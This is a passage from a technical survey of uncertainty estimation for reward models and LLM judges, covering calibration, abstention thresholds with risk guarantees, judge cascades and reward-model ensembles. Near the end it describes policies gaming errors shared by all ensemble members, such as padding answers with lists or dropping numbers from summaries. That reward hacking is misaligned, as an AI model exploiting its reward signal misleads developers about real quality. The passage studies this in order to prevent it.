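Here $p_i$ is the predicted preference on training pair *i*, and τ and λ are constants. A pair predicted at 50% adds about five times as much to the matrix as one at 95%, because pairs near 50% constrain the weights more. The reported margin is *g/u*, and dividing by *u* never changes which answer is preferred. If the raw margin *g* is 2, the prediction is about 88% for a pair close to the training data, where *u* is near 1, and 81% for a pair with *u* at 1.4.

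Xu, Lu and colleagues treat *g* as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty and *u* as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. The method needs only one model and one pass per pair, although they run each pair in both orders and average the results. The SNGP model was nearly as accurate as an ordinary pairwise model trained on the same data, scoring 87.3% on RewardBench and 68.0% on RM-Bench, compared with 87.7% and 68.7%.

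The model was trained on only 6,766 pairs from the HelpSteer2-Preference dataset, so both benchmarks were largely unlike its training data. Its average uncertainty was higher on the benchmarks than on HelpSteer2 pairs, and its accuracy on the benchmark pairs fell as uncertainty rose. The p-values were below 10⁻²⁹ on RewardBench and 10⁻¹³⁶ on RM-Bench, so the relationship is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it may still be weak. If the test treated each pair separately, those p-values would imply a correlation of only about −0.2.

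The same level of uncertainty can also go with very different error rates. The researchers report how many pairs exceed several values of *u*:

| | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty above 1.45 | 1.9% | 2.0% |
| Uncertainty above 1.40 | 9.2% | 10.7% |
| Uncertainty above 1.35 | 24.1% | 26.7% |
| Uncertainty above 1.30 | 42.5% | 44.1% |
| Average error rate | 12.7% | 32.0% |

The uncertainty estimates are nearly the same on both benchmarks, but the model makes two and a half times as many errors on RM-Bench. A likely reason is that RM-Bench pairs plain correct answers with polished wrong ones, and polished writing is familiar to the model. SNGP helps rank pairs within a benchmark, but an uncertainty estimate of 1.3 does not correspond to a fixed chance of error.

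### RewardUQ's comparison

Most studies pick one estimator and use it without comparing it with others. *RewardUQ* compares head ensembles, adapter ensembles, dropout and the Bayesian linear head under the same conditions. The researchers trained each on three preference datasets of 62,000 to 273,000 pairs and tested it on RewardBench. The base models had 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, but the researchers tried adapter ensembles and dropout, which need more compute, only on models with up to 4 billion.

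Each method gives every answer a range of plausible scores. A prediction counts as confident if the two answers' ranges don't overlap. Here is a made-up result for 1,000 pairs:

| | Confident | Unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 480 | 320 |
| Wrong | 60 | 140 |

The confident-and-right rate is 48% and the confident-and-wrong rate is 6%. Narrower ranges would raise both, so a developer has to look at them together. *RewardUQ* combines them in a ranking score, where *T* and *F* are the numbers of right and wrong predictions, and $C_T$ and $C_F$ are the confident ones among them:

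$$\frac{C_T}{T + 0.2F} - \frac{C_F}{F + 0.2T}$$

The example scores 480/840 − 60/360, or about 0.40. The score also rewards plain accuracy. If the predictor were confident on half of the right predictions and half of the wrong ones, its confidence would be useless for finding errors, but it would still score 0.20.

In *RewardUQ*, the Bayesian linear head ranked highest in most settings but did worse than the head ensemble on the UltraFeedback dataset. The starting model mattered most. Methods that use a fixed embedding did much better when they started from a Skywork-Reward-V2 model than from an ordinary Qwen3 model of the same family. With the ordinary model, they did worse than adapters and dropout, which also adjust the language model. This finding is useful because most earlier work started from general-purpose models. However, the Skywork models had already been trained on 26 million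 preference pairs, so part of the improvement that *RewardUQ* attributes to initialization comes from additional preference data.

Gains in the ranking score diminished as models grew, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. The rate of confident wrong predictions fell with model size, but more slowly than the rate of confident right predictions rose. The evidence is mixed, because in the calibration plots the smaller models were the ones slightly overconfident in their strong predictions. These results seem to show that larger models can be overconfident, but not that size generally makes calibration worse.

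The researchers did not test training outcomes because they wanted to assess the quality of the estimates separately from the effects of a particular reinforcement learning setup. Their ranking therefore does not show which estimator would produce the best policy. They also did not test SNGP or the margin on its own.

### How sure is an LLM judge?

A prompted judge has no training comparisons to measure distance from, so uncertainty estimates must come from its verdicts. The simplest estimate is stated confidence, a number between 0 and 1 that the judge is prompted to give with its verdict. Another is token probability, the probability that the model assigns to writing "A" rather than "B". Both methods take little compute but don't separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

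*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) found that both made judges overconfident, and proposed simulated annotators instead. The judge sees the same pair in five separate prompts. Each prompt includes five example comparisons labeled by one person, with a different person for each prompt, and the judge has to predict that person's choice. Averaging the five sets of token probabilities gives the verdict and its confidence. The method is meant to estimate aleatoric uncertainty, since it tries to reproduce disagreement among people, and it takes about five times as much computation as asking once.

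The researchers tested the measures against the majority vote of human raters. The table gives the calibration error on AlpacaEval first, then AUROC, an error-detection score. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Judge | Token probability | Stated confidence | Simulated annotators |
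|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.217 / 0.642 | 0.215 / 0.550 | 0.095 / 0.723 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.293 / 0.581 | 0.306 / 0.505 | 0.058 / 0.632 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.374 / 0.457 | 0.414 / 0.490 | 0.075 / 0.632 |

Mistral-7B was right on 62% of the pairs, and its calibration error of 0.374 is consistent with an average confidence of about 99%. Simulated annotators sharply reduced calibration error for all three judges and made their mistakes easier to detect. Results on Reddit summaries were similar.

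It is less clear that imitating individual people causes the gain. In one test with GPT-4-turbo, Jung and colleagues labeled the example comparisons at random. On AlpacaEval, the calibration error still fell from 0.217 to 0.113, and the detection score rose from 0.642 to 0.705. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking several times with different examples. On the summaries, random labels also improved calibration but hardly changed detection, so real labels did help there.

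Generating more written reasoning was not a good substitute for simulated annotators. Mistral-7B wrote 20 chains of reasoning per pair, and the researchers measured how much they varied. The best of these measures detected errors about as well as simulated annotators on summaries (0.650 against 0.654) but less well on AlpacaEval (0.572 against 0.632).

### Asking in both orders

Token probability also reflects position bias. A judge that strongly favors the first slot will look confident whichever answer is there. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, address this with bidirectional preference entropy. They run the judge in both orders, take the probability that it prefers answer A each time, and average the two. The uncertainty is the entropy of that average:

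$$\bar p = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(p_{\text{A first}} + p_{\text{A second}}), \qquad u = H(\bar p)$$

Suppose the judge prefers A with probability 0.95 when A comes first and 0.15 when it comes second. The average is 0.55 and its entropy is 0.69, almost the maximum. If both probabilities were 0.95, the entropy would be 0.20. Averaging over both orders takes two passes per pair, and it gives a result near 0.5 both when the judge follows position and when it rates the answers equally, so the average can't distinguish the two cases.

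Badshah and colleagues tested four judges on three sets of human-labeled pairs, leaving out ties. Because of the cost, they ran simulated annotators with only the two smallest judges. The table shows results for two of the three test sets, again with calibration error first and AUROC second.

| Judge and test set | Token probability | Stated confidence | Simulated annotators | Bidirectional entropy |
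|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MT-Bench | 0.239 / 0.658 | 0.146 / 0.497 | 0.174 / 0.594 | 0.143 / 0.685 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Chatbot Arena | 0.218 / 0.709 | 0.129 / 0.477 | 0.158 / 0.646 | 0.138 / 0.711 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, MT-Bench | 0.234 / 0.704 | 0.114 / 0.450 | 0.182 / 0.600 | 0.174 / 0.777 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, Chatbot Arena | 0.207 / 0.697 | 0.114 / 0.476 | 0.176 / 0.608 | 0.169 / 0.744 |

Stated confidence often had the lowest calibration error but was useless for detecting mistakes, which can happen when a judge gives nearly every verdict the same confidence. It was better calibrated than bidirectional entropy in seven of the 12 combinations of judge and test set, although the paper describes bidirectional entropy, its own method, as better calibrated in most cases. Bidirectional entropy had the highest score for detecting mistakes in all 12. Its advantage over token probability was large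 for some Qwen judges but only 0.001 to 0.009 for the largest judge, Llama-3.1-70B.

Both papers found that simulated annotators improve calibration over token probability, but they disagree on error detection. Jung and colleagues found that the method detects errors better than token probability does, while Badshah and colleagues found that it did worse in all six comparisons.

A difference in implementation may explain much of this. Badshah and colleagues counted the five simulated annotators' votes instead of averaging their probabilities. With two possible verdicts, the majority share can only be 60%, 80% or 100%, so many pairs get identical confidence and cannot be ranked against each other. They also drew the examples at random instead of grouping them by person, but that probably mattered less, given how well random labels worked in the earlier paper. The judges and most of the data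 differed too. Neither paper tried the obvious combination of averaging simulated annotators' probabilities over both orders.

These results may not carry over to the strongest current judges. The models tested are old, and bidirectional entropy needs access to token probabilities, which some commercial services do not provide. Badshah and colleagues also removed the request for an explanation so that the judge would give its verdict first. If a judge reasons first, the probability of its final "A" may mostly reflect the conclusion it has just written.

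### Confident errors that all the estimates share

Every method here can miss an error that the predictor makes confidently and consistently. Suppose each ensemble member's error on a pair has a shared part, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and an individual part, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The members' scores will then have a standard deviation of about 0.3, however large the shared error is. Using 300 members instead of three would estimate that spread more precisely but would not reveal the shared error.

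Ensemble members share errors because they learn from the same comparisons and usually start from the same language model. Heads that use the same embedding have even more in common. If a one-word change, like the one that made the Schrödinger's cat answer wrong, barely alters the embedding, 20 heads on top of it will not recover the difference.

Uncertainty estimates based on distance from the training data can miss errors in a similar way. A long, well-formatted answer containing a false claim can look just like the training data, so a Bayesian head or SNGP will assign the pair low uncertainty. The margin will also be large if the predictor has learned to score that style highly.

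Having an LLM judge compare two answers in both orders cancels a preference for the answer shown first, but not a preference for longer answers, which is the same in either order. Simulated annotators all run on one model, so all five can miss the same false claim. To catch such errors, a developer needs evidence that doesn't depend on the predictor, such as running the code in an answer or having people check its facts.

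## Abstaining below a confidence threshold

A confidence estimate may be good enough to identify which verdicts need checking, even though it can't catch every error. A selective judge gives a verdict only when its confidence reaches a threshold λ, and otherwise abstains. Any preference predictor can work this way, though most of the research is on LLM judges.

Coverage is the share of pairs on which the judge gives a verdict, and selective risk is the error rate among those verdicts. If *c(x)* is the judge's confidence on pair *x*, then

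$$\text{coverage} = P\big(c(x) \ge \lambda\big), \qquad \text{selective risk} = P\big(\text{verdict} \neq \text{human label} \mid c(x) \ge \lambda\big)$$

Take a made-up judge that is right on 80% of 1,000 pairs. Sort the pairs by confidence and accept them 200 at a time, starting with the most confident:

| Coverage | Errors in the last 200 accepted | Errors so far | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
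| 20% | 6 | 6 | 3.0% |
| 40% | 16 | 22 | 5.5% |
| 60% | 32 | 54 | 9.0% |
| 80% | 56 | 110 | 13.8% |
| 100% | 90 | 200 | 20.0% |

Someone who can tolerate a 10% error rate can use this judge on 60% of the pairs. The 200 least confident of those verdicts are wrong 16% of the time, because the target limits the average risk over all accepted verdicts, not the risk of each one. If confidence were unrelated to errors, the risk would be about 20% in every row and no threshold would help.

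### Why a threshold of 0.9 does not give 90% accuracy

For a perfectly calibrated judge, a threshold of 0.9 would be stricter than needed to get 90% of accepted verdicts right. If half the accepted verdicts had 95% confidence and half had 85%, a threshold of 0.85 would give 90% accuracy.

Judges tend to be overconfident, so the threshold is usually too low. Jung and colleagues wanted GPT-4-turbo to agree with people on 85% of accepted Chatbot Arena pairs and set the threshold at 0.85. The judge accepted 95% of the pairs and reached the target in only one of 1,000 random splits of the data. Badshah and colleagues tried a threshold of 0.9 with four judges on MT-Bench, and 18% to 25% of the accepted verdicts were wrong.

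A developer can instead collect human labels for some pairs and choose the lowest confidence threshold at which the observed error rate is within the target. This works better, but the observed rate is only an estimate, so the true error rate at the chosen threshold is about as likely to be above the target as below it. Two calibration procedures add a safety margin.

### Two calibration procedures

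The procedure in *Trust or Escalate* tests thresholds from strict to loose. It starts at a value such as 0.999 and counts the calibration pairs the judge would accept, *n*, and the errors among them, *k*. It then calculates the highest true error rate that could plausibly have produced so few errors:

$$R^{+} = \sup\big\{R : P(\mathrm{Bin}(n,R) \le k) \ge \delta\big\}$$

Bin(*n*, *R*) is the number of errors in *n* verdicts that are each wrong with probability *R*, and δ is the accepted chance of failure, which is 10% in the experiments. If R⁺ is at most the target risk α, the procedure tries a slightly looser threshold. The first time R⁺ exceeds α, it stops and keeps the last threshold that passed.

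Testing many thresholds would normally make it more likely that a bad one passes by luck. The fixed order prevents this because the procedure can select a threshold whose true risk is too high only if it passes the first such threshold it reaches, which happens with probability at most δ.

SCOPE, the procedure of Badshah and colleagues, treats the target as a budget. Every correct accepted verdict adds α to the budget and every wrong one uses up 1 − α. The procedure takes the loosest threshold at which

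$$k - \alpha n \le -1$$

The −1 leaves room for the next, unlabeled pair, which can use up at most 1 − α. SCOPE checks all the thresholds, even after one fails.

Suppose the target is 10% and a threshold accepts 100 calibration pairs. With 5 errors, the bound in *Trust or Escalate* is about 9.1%, so the threshold passes. With 6 errors it is about 10.3%, so the threshold fails. SCOPE allows 9 errors, since 9 − 10 = −1. The gap narrows as the number of pairs grows:

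| Accepted calibration pairs | Errors allowed, *Trust or Escalate* | Errors allowed, SCOPE |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Cannot pass | 0 |
| 22 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 5 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 87 | 99 |

*Trust or Escalate* guarantees that at least 90% of calibration sets give a threshold whose true risk is within the target. SCOPE guarantees only that the risk is within the target on average over calibration sets, so one set might give a threshold with 8% risk and another one with 12%. A developer who calibrates once and then judges a million pairs has good reason to prefer the stricter guarantee.

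SCOPE's guarantee also seems to need an assumption missing from its theorem. The theorem requires only exchangeability, which here means roughly that the calibration pairs and new pairs come from the same source. But a judge might be wrong on 12% of pairs whatever its confidence. There is a 28% chance (0.88¹⁰) that this judge's ten most confident calibration verdicts are all correct, which is enough to satisfy the rule. Whenever SCOPE finds a threshold for this judge, 12% of accepted verdicts will be wrong, so the risk cannot average 10%. This happens because SCOPE searches for the loosest threshold that passes, and the budget can go up or down as the threshold loosens. The problem probably matters little when confidence separates right from wrong verdicts well, as it did in the experiments below.

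### From cheap judges to strong ones

Jung and colleagues combine their thresholds with a cascade. Mistral-7B judges each pair first. If its confidence is too low, the pair goes to GPT-3.5-turbo and then, if necessary, to GPT-4-turbo. If GPT-4-turbo is not confident enough either, the cascade abstains.

Each judge has its own threshold, calibrated on the pairs that the cheaper judges left undecided. The cascade's risk is a weighted average of the judges' risks, so it meets the target if every judge does. Setting δ to 3.3% for each of the three judges keeps the total chance of failure at 10%, but lowers the number of errors allowed per 100 accepted pairs from 5 to 4.

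The table shows results on Reddit summaries with a target of 90% agreement with people. Each of the 1,000 runs used 500 calibration pairs.

| Method | Coverage | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, no abstention | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4-turbo, threshold of 0.9 | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo, uncorrected threshold from calibration pairs | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Cascade with corrected thresholds | 55.7% | 90.8% |

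The safety margin appears to reduce coverage very little here, but the last two rows also use different judges, so comparing them does not isolate the margin's effect. GPT-4-turbo gave 43.5% of the cascade's verdicts on the summaries and 17.5% on Chatbot Arena with an 85% target.

How much money a cascade saves depends on how it measures confidence. On Chatbot Arena, a cascade with five simulated annotators per judge cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every pair. With one simulated annotator per judge, the cascade cost 0.66 times as much as asking GPT-4, and coverage fell only from 63.2% to 60.9%.

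Weak judges can be useful if they abstain often enough. In another test on Chatbot Arena, with a target of 80% agreement with people, a cascade without GPT-4 judged 68% of the pairs and agreed with people on 80.3% of those, at about an eighth of GPT-4's cost. GPT-4 agreed with people on 77.8% when it judged every pair. But a cascade cannot fix the cheap judge's confident mistakes, because those pairs never reach a stronger judge. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) also cites earlier work in which cheap decision models and LLM judges made errors on the same items, which would limit the benefit of passing pairs to a stronger judge.

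Jung and colleagues collected three to five human judgments on each of 600 Arena pairs to see what kinds of pairs the cascade leaves out. On average, 90% of raters sided with the majority on pairs the cascade judged, and 82% on pairs where it abstained. With so few raters, the average would be about 69% to 75% even if opinion were evenly split. The abstained pairs were therefore more contested than the judged ones, but people still had a clear preference on many of them. The similarity of the two answers in length or wording did not differ significantly between judged and abstained pairs.

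*Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) has several judges vote together instead of asking them in turn. It uses the same voting rule for calibration and for new pairs, so the risk guarantee still applies.

### Coverage for judges of different sizes

Badshah and colleagues tested SCOPE with a 10% target on 2,000 pairs per benchmark. They used half the pairs for calibration and averaged the results over 1,000 random splits. The table gives coverage, with the error rate without abstention in parentheses.

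| Judge | MT-Bench | RewardBench | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.6% (26.9%) | 59.4% (24.3%) | 43.0% (24.9%) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.4% (24.8%) | 89.2% (15.0%) | 46.6% (22.1%) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 50.2% (21.7%) | 98.3% (12.0%) | 55.1% (21.9%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 54.3% (24.5%) | 93.5% (13.4%) | 58.3% (19.8%) |

The average risk was between 9.7% and 9.9% in all 12 cases. With averages so close to the 10% limit, many individual splits probably exceeded it, which SCOPE's guarantee allows.

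Larger judges generally cover more pairs, but coverage depends on more than accuracy. On MT-Bench, the 32-billion-parameter judge made fewer errors than the 70-billion-parameter one but covered fewer pairs, so its confidence must have been a worse guide to which of its verdicts were wrong. Stricter targets reduce coverage sharply. With a 5% target, the smallest judge gave a verdict on only 1.8% of MT-Bench pairs and the largest on 7.2%.

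The paper also reports that SCOPE accepted up to 2.4 times as many verdicts as an uncorrected threshold. The gain almost certainly comes from measuring confidence with bidirectional entropy instead of the token probability used for the uncorrected threshold. SCOPE's rule is stricter, so it could not accept more verdicts if both used the same confidence scores.

### Looking for evidence before abstaining

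A judge with low confidence about a fact could look it up. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) tests this on judges that decide whether a single answer to a factual question is correct. The judge first relies on what it learned in training. If its confidence is below a threshold, it reads the top three results of a web search and judges again. If its confidence is then below a second threshold, it abstains.

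The table shows how much retrieval raised coverage at a 20% error target, using an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge:

| Questions | Who wrote the answers | Coverage without search | Coverage with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | Qwen3-8B | 7% | 82% |
| HotpotQA | Qwen3-8B | 5% | 74% |
| NQ-Open | Llama-3.1-70B | 22% | 47% |
| HotpotQA | Llama-3.1-70B | 27% | 47% |

The gain was smaller when the stronger model wrote the answers. Search also made the judges less confident on 14% to 29% of questions, so the second threshold is necessary.

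The average error rate stayed within the target in every setting, but the formal guarantee covers only a pair of thresholds fixed in advance. The method instead searches every combination, up to a million pairs for 1,000 calibration questions, and picks the one with the highest coverage. A conservative version corrects for this search by dividing the 5% chance of failure by the number of combinations, but the main results do not use it.

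Search results also change over time. When the researchers repeated the searches about three months later, 40% to 47% of the top three pages overlapped with the earlier ones. With the old thresholds, errors stayed within the target and coverage changed by at most 6 points.

The same approach could help when one answer in a preference pair contains a false claim, as in the election pair. It would not help with the two Hawaii posts, because no web page can show which one people would enjoy more.

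### Abstaining on a fixed share of pairs

A developer may be limited by how many pairs people can check. In *Bounded-Abstention Pairwise Learning to Rank*, Ferrara, Pugnana and colleagues (2025) fix the coverage in advance and minimize the error rate. They prove that the best policy is to abstain on the pairs with the highest chance of error. If people can check 200 of every 1,000 pairs, the developer would set the threshold so that the judge abstains on the least confident 20% of calibration pairs. Choosing this threshold requires no human labels.

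On four datasets of search results, coverage was within about 0.2 percentage points of the requested level, and accuracy rose as the system abstained more. Confidence and margin worked well as measures of risk. When the probabilities came from a Bradley–Terry model with ties, entropy did worse than abstaining at random.

With only two outcomes, entropy and confidence rank pairs identically. When ties are a third outcome, the rankings can differ. Suppose the probabilities of a win, a loss and a tie are 50%, 50% and 0% for one pair, and 55%, 22.5% and 22.5% for another. The second pair has the higher entropy, so an entropy rule abstains on it first, even though its most likely outcome has a probability of 55%, compared with 50% for the first pair.

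Abstaining on a fixed share of pairs does not limit the error rate on the rest. If a judge is wrong on 40% of pairs, abstaining on a fifth of them may still leave it wrong on more than 30% of the pairs it still judges. The method targets pairs that are hard to call, but Ferrara and colleagues leave pairs unlike the training data to future work.

### Calibration pairs and new pairs

The risk guarantees of *Trust or Escalate* and SCOPE depend on new pairs resembling the calibration pairs. *Trust or Escalate* tested this by calibrating on answers from some chatbots and judging answers from others. At the 85% target, coverage fell from 63.2% in the ordinary test to 55.4%, but 91% of runs still met the target. This is encouraging, but the shift was mild because the paper split a single pool of Arena chatbots at random, so the new ones were not systematically better or more recent.

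Thresholds fail more often under larger shifts. Saeed and colleagues studied small language models that choose from a list of options, such as the topic of a news story. They set thresholds with a strict-to-loose test like the one in *Trust or Escalate*, again with a 10% target and a 10% chance of failure. When confidence was the probability of the top option, the models exceeded the target in 5 to 15 of 27 tests on new kinds of data. A learned score that combined several warning signs reduced this to 3 to 5. The learned score had an advantage because it was trained partly on two deliberately shifted datasets, and a developer could do something similar by including unusual pairs in the calibration set. Saeed and colleagues note that no guarantee is possible for shifts the calibration data do not cover.

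Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, prove that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee calibration in a new domain from labeled old data and unlabeled new data. For example, the answers and the judge's scores could look the same in two new domains, even though the judge is always right in one and right half the time in the other. Any confidence the developer assigns would then be off by at least 25 percentage points in one of them.

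A few labels from a new domain help considerably. Afrin and Shihab tested 13 judges that state how likely a single answer is to be correct, across eight domains such as math, code and summaries. Corrections fitted on another domain had a harm rate of 34%, compared with 9% for a simpler correction fitted on just 16 labels from the new domain. Each domain had only 40 items, so the results for each are noisy. Sixteen labels are still too few to certify a threshold by the method in *Trust or Escalate*, which needs at least 22 accepted pairs for a 10% target even if the judge makes no mistakes.

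### Ties, topics and skewed rankings

Even when new pairs do resemble the calibration pairs, a guarantee can mean less than it appears to.

SCOPE's tests and most of those in *Trust or Escalate* leave out pairs that people called ties. In practice, nobody knows beforehand which pairs are ties. If a judge is right on 90% of the accepted pairs that have a winner, but people would call a tenth of all accepted pairs a tie, it agrees with people on only 81% of accepted pairs. *Trust or Escalate* did include ties in one test, on the Auto-J benchmark. When GPT-4 judged every pair, it agreed with people on 63% of them. The cascade met a target of 80% agreement in 90% of runs, but it accepted only 43% of pairs.

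The guarantee also applies to all accepted pairs together. Suppose a judge accepts 900 cooking pairs with a 5% error rate and 100 tax pairs with a 50% error rate. Its overall risk is 9.5%, which meets a 10% target even though its tax verdicts are no better than chance. As with calibration bins, setting a separate threshold for each topic fixes this.

If the raters who gave the calibration labels favor polished answers over correct ones, the procedure certifies agreement with that preference. *CS-WCP* (2026), which studies related guarantees for LLM judges, states more generally that such guarantees don't show that a judge is unbiased or accurate.

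Abstention can also change which of two systems looks better, even if every accepted verdict is correct. Here is a made-up comparison of systems X and Y on 1,000 questions:

| Questions | X wins | Y wins |
|---|---|---|
| 600 easy ones, which the judge accepts | 360 | 240 |
| 400 hard ones, on which it abstains | 120 | 280 |
| All 1,000 | 480 | 520 |

Y is slightly better overall, but X wins 60% of the pairs the judge decides. An evaluator can avoid this error by having people judge a random sample of the abstained pairs. If people prefer Y in 70 of 100 sampled pairs, scaling up to all 400 abstained pairs recovers the correct totals.

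Another useful check is whether abstention changes the mix of outcomes. Ferrara and colleagues found that, in their search results, the shares of wins, losses and ties among accepted pairs stayed nearly constant as coverage fell. In the example above, the same check on labeled pairs would show X's share rising from 48% to 60%.

### Approving a judge as a whole

A different approach is to test whether an LLM judge is good enough to replace a human rater and, if it is, use all of its verdicts. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a statistical test for this, which requires at least three people to label the same 50 to 100 items.

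The test leaves out one person at a time and compares how well that person and the judge agree with the remaining people. Suppose the first two people pick A from a pair, the third picks B, and the judge picks A. With the third person left out, the judge agrees with both of the others and the third person agrees with neither, so the judge does better. With the first person left out, that person and the judge each agree with one of the other two, which counts as a success for both.

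Over all the items, let $\rho^{\text{judge}}$ be the share on which the judge does at least as well as the person left out, and $\rho^{\text{person}}$ the share on which the person does at least as well as the judge. The judge beats that person if a significance test supports

$$\rho^{\text{judge}} > \rho^{\text{person}} - \varepsilon$$

The allowance ε reflects how much cheaper the judge is than people. In the paper's experiments, it ranges from 0.1 for crowdworkers to 0.2 for experts. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the people after correcting for multiple tests.

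In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon and colleagues tested six language models on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. The main results, which use a plain prompt without examples, are less encouraging for preference judging. On MT-Bench, where experts compared conversations with chatbots, no model beat any expert, even with the allowance of 0.2. GPT-4o came closest, doing at least as well as the left-out expert on 77% of pairs on average. Each pair had only about two expert labels, so this failure does not prove that the models were worse than the experts.

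This test cannot be used on most preference datasets because different people label different pairs. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) does not require the same people to label every pair. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's label, and compares agreement among the three labels with and without the replacement. By default, the judge passes if the replacement raises disagreement by no more than 10%, with a margin for sampling error.

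Across 18 language models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, the judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or 35%. Using the best of five prompting techniques for each judge raised this to 47%, but that figure is somewhat inflated because every judge had several chances to pass.

Neither test limits how often a judge is wrong. On a task where people often disagree, a judge can pass while contradicting the majority on many items, because individual people do too. Omar and colleagues also warn that a judge can pass while disagreeing with a smaller group of raters. A judge that fails as a general replacement may still be useful on the pairs where it is confident. On the MT-Bench pairs without ties, SCOPE kept a 7-billion-parameter judge's average error rate below 10% by accepting only a quarter of its verdicts.

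## Acting on uncertainty during training

An evaluator can leave an uncertain pair undecided, but during training even ignoring a pair affects what the policy learns, because the training loop has already sampled the answers and is about to update the policy. The developer can drop the pair, count it as a tie, lower the reward for uncertain answers, let the predictor reason for longer, or ask a stronger judge or a person.

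### What each choice does to the update

Take the three answers from the RLOO example again. Answer 1 is the best, but the pairwise model gets the comparison between answers 1 and 3 backwards. Suppose an uncertainty estimate flags that pair. The advantages then depend on what the developer does with it:

| Treatment of the flagged pair | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the wrong difference, −2 | −0.5 | −0.25 | 0.75 |
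| Count it as a tie, 0 | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Drop it and average the other comparisons | 1 | −0.25 | −0.5 |
| Ask a judge that gets it right, 2.94 | 1.97 | −0.25 | −1.72 |
| Ask a judge that gets it wrong, −2.94 | −0.97 | −0.25 | 1.22 |

The last two rows assume that the developer treats the judge's verdict as 95% certain, which corresponds to a margin of 2.94. A tie or a dropped pair is enough to return answer 1 to first place. Asking a judge has the largest effect in either direction, because it replaces a doubtful margin with a nearly certain one. Asking a judge or using longer reasoning helps only if the result is much more accurate than the predictor on these particular pairs.

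Lowering the reward works differently, because it trains the policy to avoid the uncertain answer. Taking one point off answer 3 lowers its advantage by 1 and raises the advantages of the other two answers by 0.5 each. If all three answers are equally uncertain, the penalties cancel and the update stays the same.

These choices also affect which prompts the policy learns from. If every pair for a prompt is a tie, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing about quality from that prompt. A developer who drops or ties many pairs therefore trains mostly on prompts that are easy for the predictor, whereas referral keeps the hard prompts and gives them large updates. With GRPO's rescaling, however, a group with only one decisive comparison left can change the policy as much as a group with many.

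In direct preference optimization, a dropped pair has no effect on training, but a pair labeled as a tie does. The tie counts as half a vote for each answer, which pulls the relative probability of the two answers back toward its value in the starting model.

### Penalties for uncertain answers

The oldest of these methods for language models uses an ensemble of reward models and lowers the reward where its members disagree. If member *k* gives an answer the score $r_k$, the two standard rules are

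$$R_{\text{worst case}} = \min_k r_k, \qquad R_{\text{weighted}} = \bar r - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(r_k)$$

Suppose three members each give answer A 2 points, and give answer B 5, 3 and 1 points. B has the higher average, 3 to 2. The worst-case rule gives B only 1 point, and the uncertainty-weighted rule with λ = 0.5 gives it 1.67. Both rules still give A 2 points, so both favor A.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested these rules with a gold model, as in the overoptimization experiments described earlier. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy had 1.4 billion, and most of the reward models had 44 million. Each ensemble had five reward models trained on the same comparisons with different random seeds. In one version of the experiment, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to simulate disagreement among raters.

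With best-of-N selection from up to 12,500 answers, neither rule led to overoptimization, but averaging the ensemble members' scores did when the labels were noisy. Compared with a single reward model, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. With PPO, both rules reduced overoptimization but needed a small KL penalty weight of 0.01 to prevent it. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final score.

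But the flipped labels were random, whereas real raters share habits such as favoring long answers. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human comparisons and reached a more cautious conclusion. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, then turned each into five reward models. The 25 reward models of each size were almost equally accurate on ordinary test pairs, but two from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best.

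Ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs worked best. In best-of-N selection on Reddit summaries, the largest single reward models chose summaries that beat those of the starting policy 85.3% of the time. An ensemble whose members shared one pretraining run reached 87.3%, and one with members from five runs reached 90%. Cautious rules for combining the members' scores generally did little better than a plain average, and taking the minimum was usually worse.

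Even the best ensembles did not stop the policy from exploiting errors that all the members shared. Eisenstein and colleagues found five examples across three tasks:

| Training goal | What the policy learned to do |
|---|---|
| Helpful answers | Write lists in about 50% of answers, compared with about 8% in the preference data |
| Good summaries | Write summaries twice as long, and copy passages twice as long from the source |
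| Factual summaries | Write shorter summaries and leave out numbers |

Every member rewarded these habits, so there was no disagreement to penalize. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policy moved far from the training data, where all the members made the same extrapolation errors.

Both 2023 studies used models that are very small by current standards, so their percentages are mainly of historical interest, but their explanation has held up better. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove that averaging more reward models removes their independent errors but leaves the policy optimizing whatever bias they share. The effect of the independent errors is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of models, so going from 5 models to 20 only halves it. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) likewise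 warns that using different seeds or models does not guarantee different errors on the answers a policy finds.

### Newer penalties

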